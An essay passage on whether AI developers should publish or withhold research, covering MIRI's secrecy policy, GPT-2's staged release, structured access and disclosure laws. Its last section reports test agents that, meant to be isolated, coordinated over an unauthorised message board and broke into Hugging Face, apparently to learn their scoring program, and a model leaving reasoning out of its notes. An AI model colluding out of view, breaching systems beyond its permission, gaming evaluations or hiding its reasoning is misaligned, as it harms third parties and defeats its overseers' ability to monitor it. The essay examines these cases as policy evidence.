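Without a fix, the higher rate of attack continues, and in the example more than 99.9% of the servers would be compromised within two years. A virus with no vaccine is closer to this case. In 2011 two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to leave out key details but changed its mind after they revised their papers, and both were published in 2012. Publication helped defenders somewhat, since health officials could look for the same mutations in wild birds, but there is no equivalent of a software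 update that would make the world's population immune.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where publication often favours defenders, and that these researchers can't assume publication will do so in AI. Some misuse of AI exploits people rather than software. If a published model writes convincing lies, its maker can't release a patch that stops readers from believing them.

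The balance also depends on how the developer released the model. If someone publishes a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, a company that hosts the model can update it for all users the same day. But the trick will keep working on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Opening first and closing later

Developers could also share their methods now and stop when dangerous AI is near. Bostrom points out that if it is still far off, anything published today would probably have spread by the time it arrives even if kept secret, so publishing does little to bring competitors closer together in the final race.

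OpenAI said early on that it might share some kinds of research and withhold others. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes its charter, in which OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI also expected sharing safety research to become more important.

The first difficulty is knowing when to stop publishing. Google published the transformer five years before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone would have called it the last safe moment to publish. Closing also becomes less effective over time, because a company can't take back what others have already read. Bostrom notes that if switching from closed to open is easier than the reverse, a developer that starts out open gives up a valuable option.

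His main objection is that a developer's openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI if the developer can stop being open later. A developer may plan to stop sharing at the critical moment, which is when competitors most want it to share. Publishing weights doesn't solve this, because the developer can still keep its next model secret.

Bostrom suggests other ways for developers to give each other a stake in the outcome, such as running joint research projects or owning shares in one another. A company that owns a tenth of its competitor gets a tenth of the profits if the competitor wins. These arrangements don't require publishing any methods, and a contract can make them harder to break than a publication policy. Google is a large investor in Anthropic, though the two still compete hard.

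### MIRI closes its research

In November 2018 MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because release would improve safety. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand and control, and it gave several reasons for working on them in private:

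- **Danger.** A deep enough insight into how to make AI safe might also help others make it more powerful, perhaps five or ten years later.
- **Freedom to think.** Researchers avoided ideas that might be dangerous to share, and said they thought more freely at retreats where everything was confidential.
- **Time.** Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders was slow, and few outsiders seemed to benefit.

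The second reason, perhaps the strongest, is that researchers who must publish everything have to consider the danger of an idea before they mention it to a colleague. Under MIRI's policy, they could discuss the idea first and decide later whether to publish it. MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems.

Two years later, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the main project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares didn't know whether to blame how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

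This doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, since most attempts at something so ambitious would fail even if the research were public. But MIRI had expected privacy to help it reach critical insights sooner, and there is no sign that it did. An outside expert might have spotted a flaw in the theory earlier, though MIRI may have been right that few outsiders understood its work well enough to help.

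When MIRI announced the policy, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios it would be useful because it would generate data about the consequences. The policy has generated very little data, because outsiders can't examine what MIRI withheld. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that for some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out. Other researchers could therefore spend years repeating its mistakes. Outsiders also can't tell whether any of the withheld ideas would have helped people build more powerful AI. The leading developers made rapid progress without them, by enlarging the kind of system that MIRI was trying to avoid.

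MIRI kept publishing some of its work. In its 2020 update, it listed a dozen or more public papers and posts, including new mathematical models of agents and of reasoning under uncertainty, but warned that they didn't represent its research as a whole. By January 2024 it expected to put policy and public communication ahead of research. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described candid communication as a good default. This is consistent with the earlier secrecy because he was talking about MIRI's view of the danger, which is safe to share even if some technical ideas are not.

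### From GPT-2 to restricted hacking models

OpenAI released GPT-2 more gradually. In February 2019 it published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It released the two middle versions in May and August and the largest in November. Commey calls this the standard example of using time as a policy instrument.

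The delay was shorter than OpenAI intended. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the largest version, which they built from OpenAI's published description with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that if two students could copy the model, withholding it would not stop a serious attacker. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, well-funded attackers could have obtained the model anyway, so the delay mainly affected people without the money or skill to copy it.

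OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have worked, but it is more likely that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Far better writing models became freely available within a few years. The delay did give OpenAI time to work with outside researchers and build a program to detect GPT-2's writing. It was reasonable practice for releasing more dangerous models, though a staged release can only delay public access to the weights.

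With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI switched to structured access, in which customers sent text to a model on the company's computers and got an answer back. This let OpenAI watch for misuse and cut people off. It kept a waiting list until November 2021.

| Model | Who could use it | Did users get the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Anyone, with larger versions added over nine months | Yes |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Approved customers, then most people who signed up | No |
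| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Selected organisations | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | A small group of testers for its full hacking abilities; customers for a version that refuses advanced hacking requests | No |

Structured access is safer because the developer keeps control of the model, but that control also makes it worse for science. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users only a few days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a programming model that many published studies had used. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept the model available to them. Anyone with the weights could have kept repeating those studies without OpenAI's permission.

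The restricted releases of 2026, such as that of Mythos Preview, gave defenders a head start. This works well for software because one company's fix can protect millions of users. It helps less when a single volunteer maintains an important program, as with XZ Utils, unless the AI developer gives that person access or a company with access fixes the program.

Commey lists other drawbacks of controlled access. Price or eligibility rules can exclude people, and the provider may see users' questions. A bank that uses a hosted model to find security holes in its systems may have to reveal those holes to the provider. Attackers may also find ways around a hosted model's safeguards, although the provider can respond by improving them.

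### What developers have to disclose

In a restricted release, the developer chooses what to reveal. In October 2024 Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst much more sceptical of AI regulation, agreed that developers should have to disclose some things. They wanted companies to tell the public when they first saw a major new capability in a model, even before its release. Companies would also publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow and their arguments that the models are safe. In addition, companies would protect employees who report dangers.

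In the AI Futures Project essay on secret AGI, Kokotajlo proposed going further. Once a model reached certain test scores, its developer would keep a public table of its best internal results. The developer would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model still in use inside the company, so that they could look for faults. Employees could criticise the company's safety arguments in public without asking permission.

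The table of results would reveal little about methods. Giving 10,000 people access to the model is riskier, because if one in 1,000 would secretly pass its answers to a competitor, the group would include about ten such people. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks company leaders exaggerate this harm, because China's government will probably know about the project anyway. His argument supports publishing results more than it supports giving so many people access, since knowing that a model exists is much less useful than being able to copy its answers.

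The laws that governments have passed require less than this, and send much of the information to officials instead of the public.

| Law | What the public gets | What officials get | Time limit for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
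| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The developer's safety framework | Incident reports | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of the training data | Technical documents and risk assessments | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

California's rule on internal use comes closest to addressing Kokotajlo's worry, because it covers models that a company has not released. But the public doesn't see the summaries it requires, so the rule only adds some officials to the small group that knows about these models. Companies may also black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. The European code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, though the Act still binds the company.

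The definitions matter as much as the time limits. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after its security team documented it, about twice California's limit. But most of California's incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a foreign statistics portal and hurt nobody might not count. Such a breach can still be a valuable warning, and publishing it after the repair would help competitors little.

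### Outside evaluators and the Hugging Face reports

Evaluators who work inside a company can examine evidence that the company would never publish. They could read a model's training records, test it with its safeguards removed and publish only their conclusions. Their role resembles that of the trusted neutral party that Bostrom suggested could monitor progress at different organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators.

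If a company can choose its evaluators, limit what they see and approve what they publish, it has a reason to prefer lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks picked the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and many bonds with the highest rating failed in the crisis. An evaluator would be more convincing if someone outside the company appointed it and it could publish its concerns without the company's permission.

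The break-in at Hugging Face shows what outside investigation can add. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports on it. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying more to learn how the program scoring their test worked than to steal the answers.

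The public learned a lot about a model that OpenAI had been testing internally, and the findings could help other developers keep their agents apart. OpenAI did not have to publish the model's weights or training method for this to happen.

Hugging Face had its own records of the attackers' actions, so OpenAI was not the only source for what happened on Hugging Face's computers. But only someone with access to OpenAI's records can confirm what the agents said to each other and how many stayed out of the attack.

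The agents' motives are even harder to determine. An investigator can read the reasoning that an agent wrote down, but Anthropic had already caught an early version of Mythos Preview leaving part of its reasoning out of its notes. Other researchers could test METR's explanation by rerunning the same agents with a different scoring program and seeing whether they still attacked, but only if they had access to the model.
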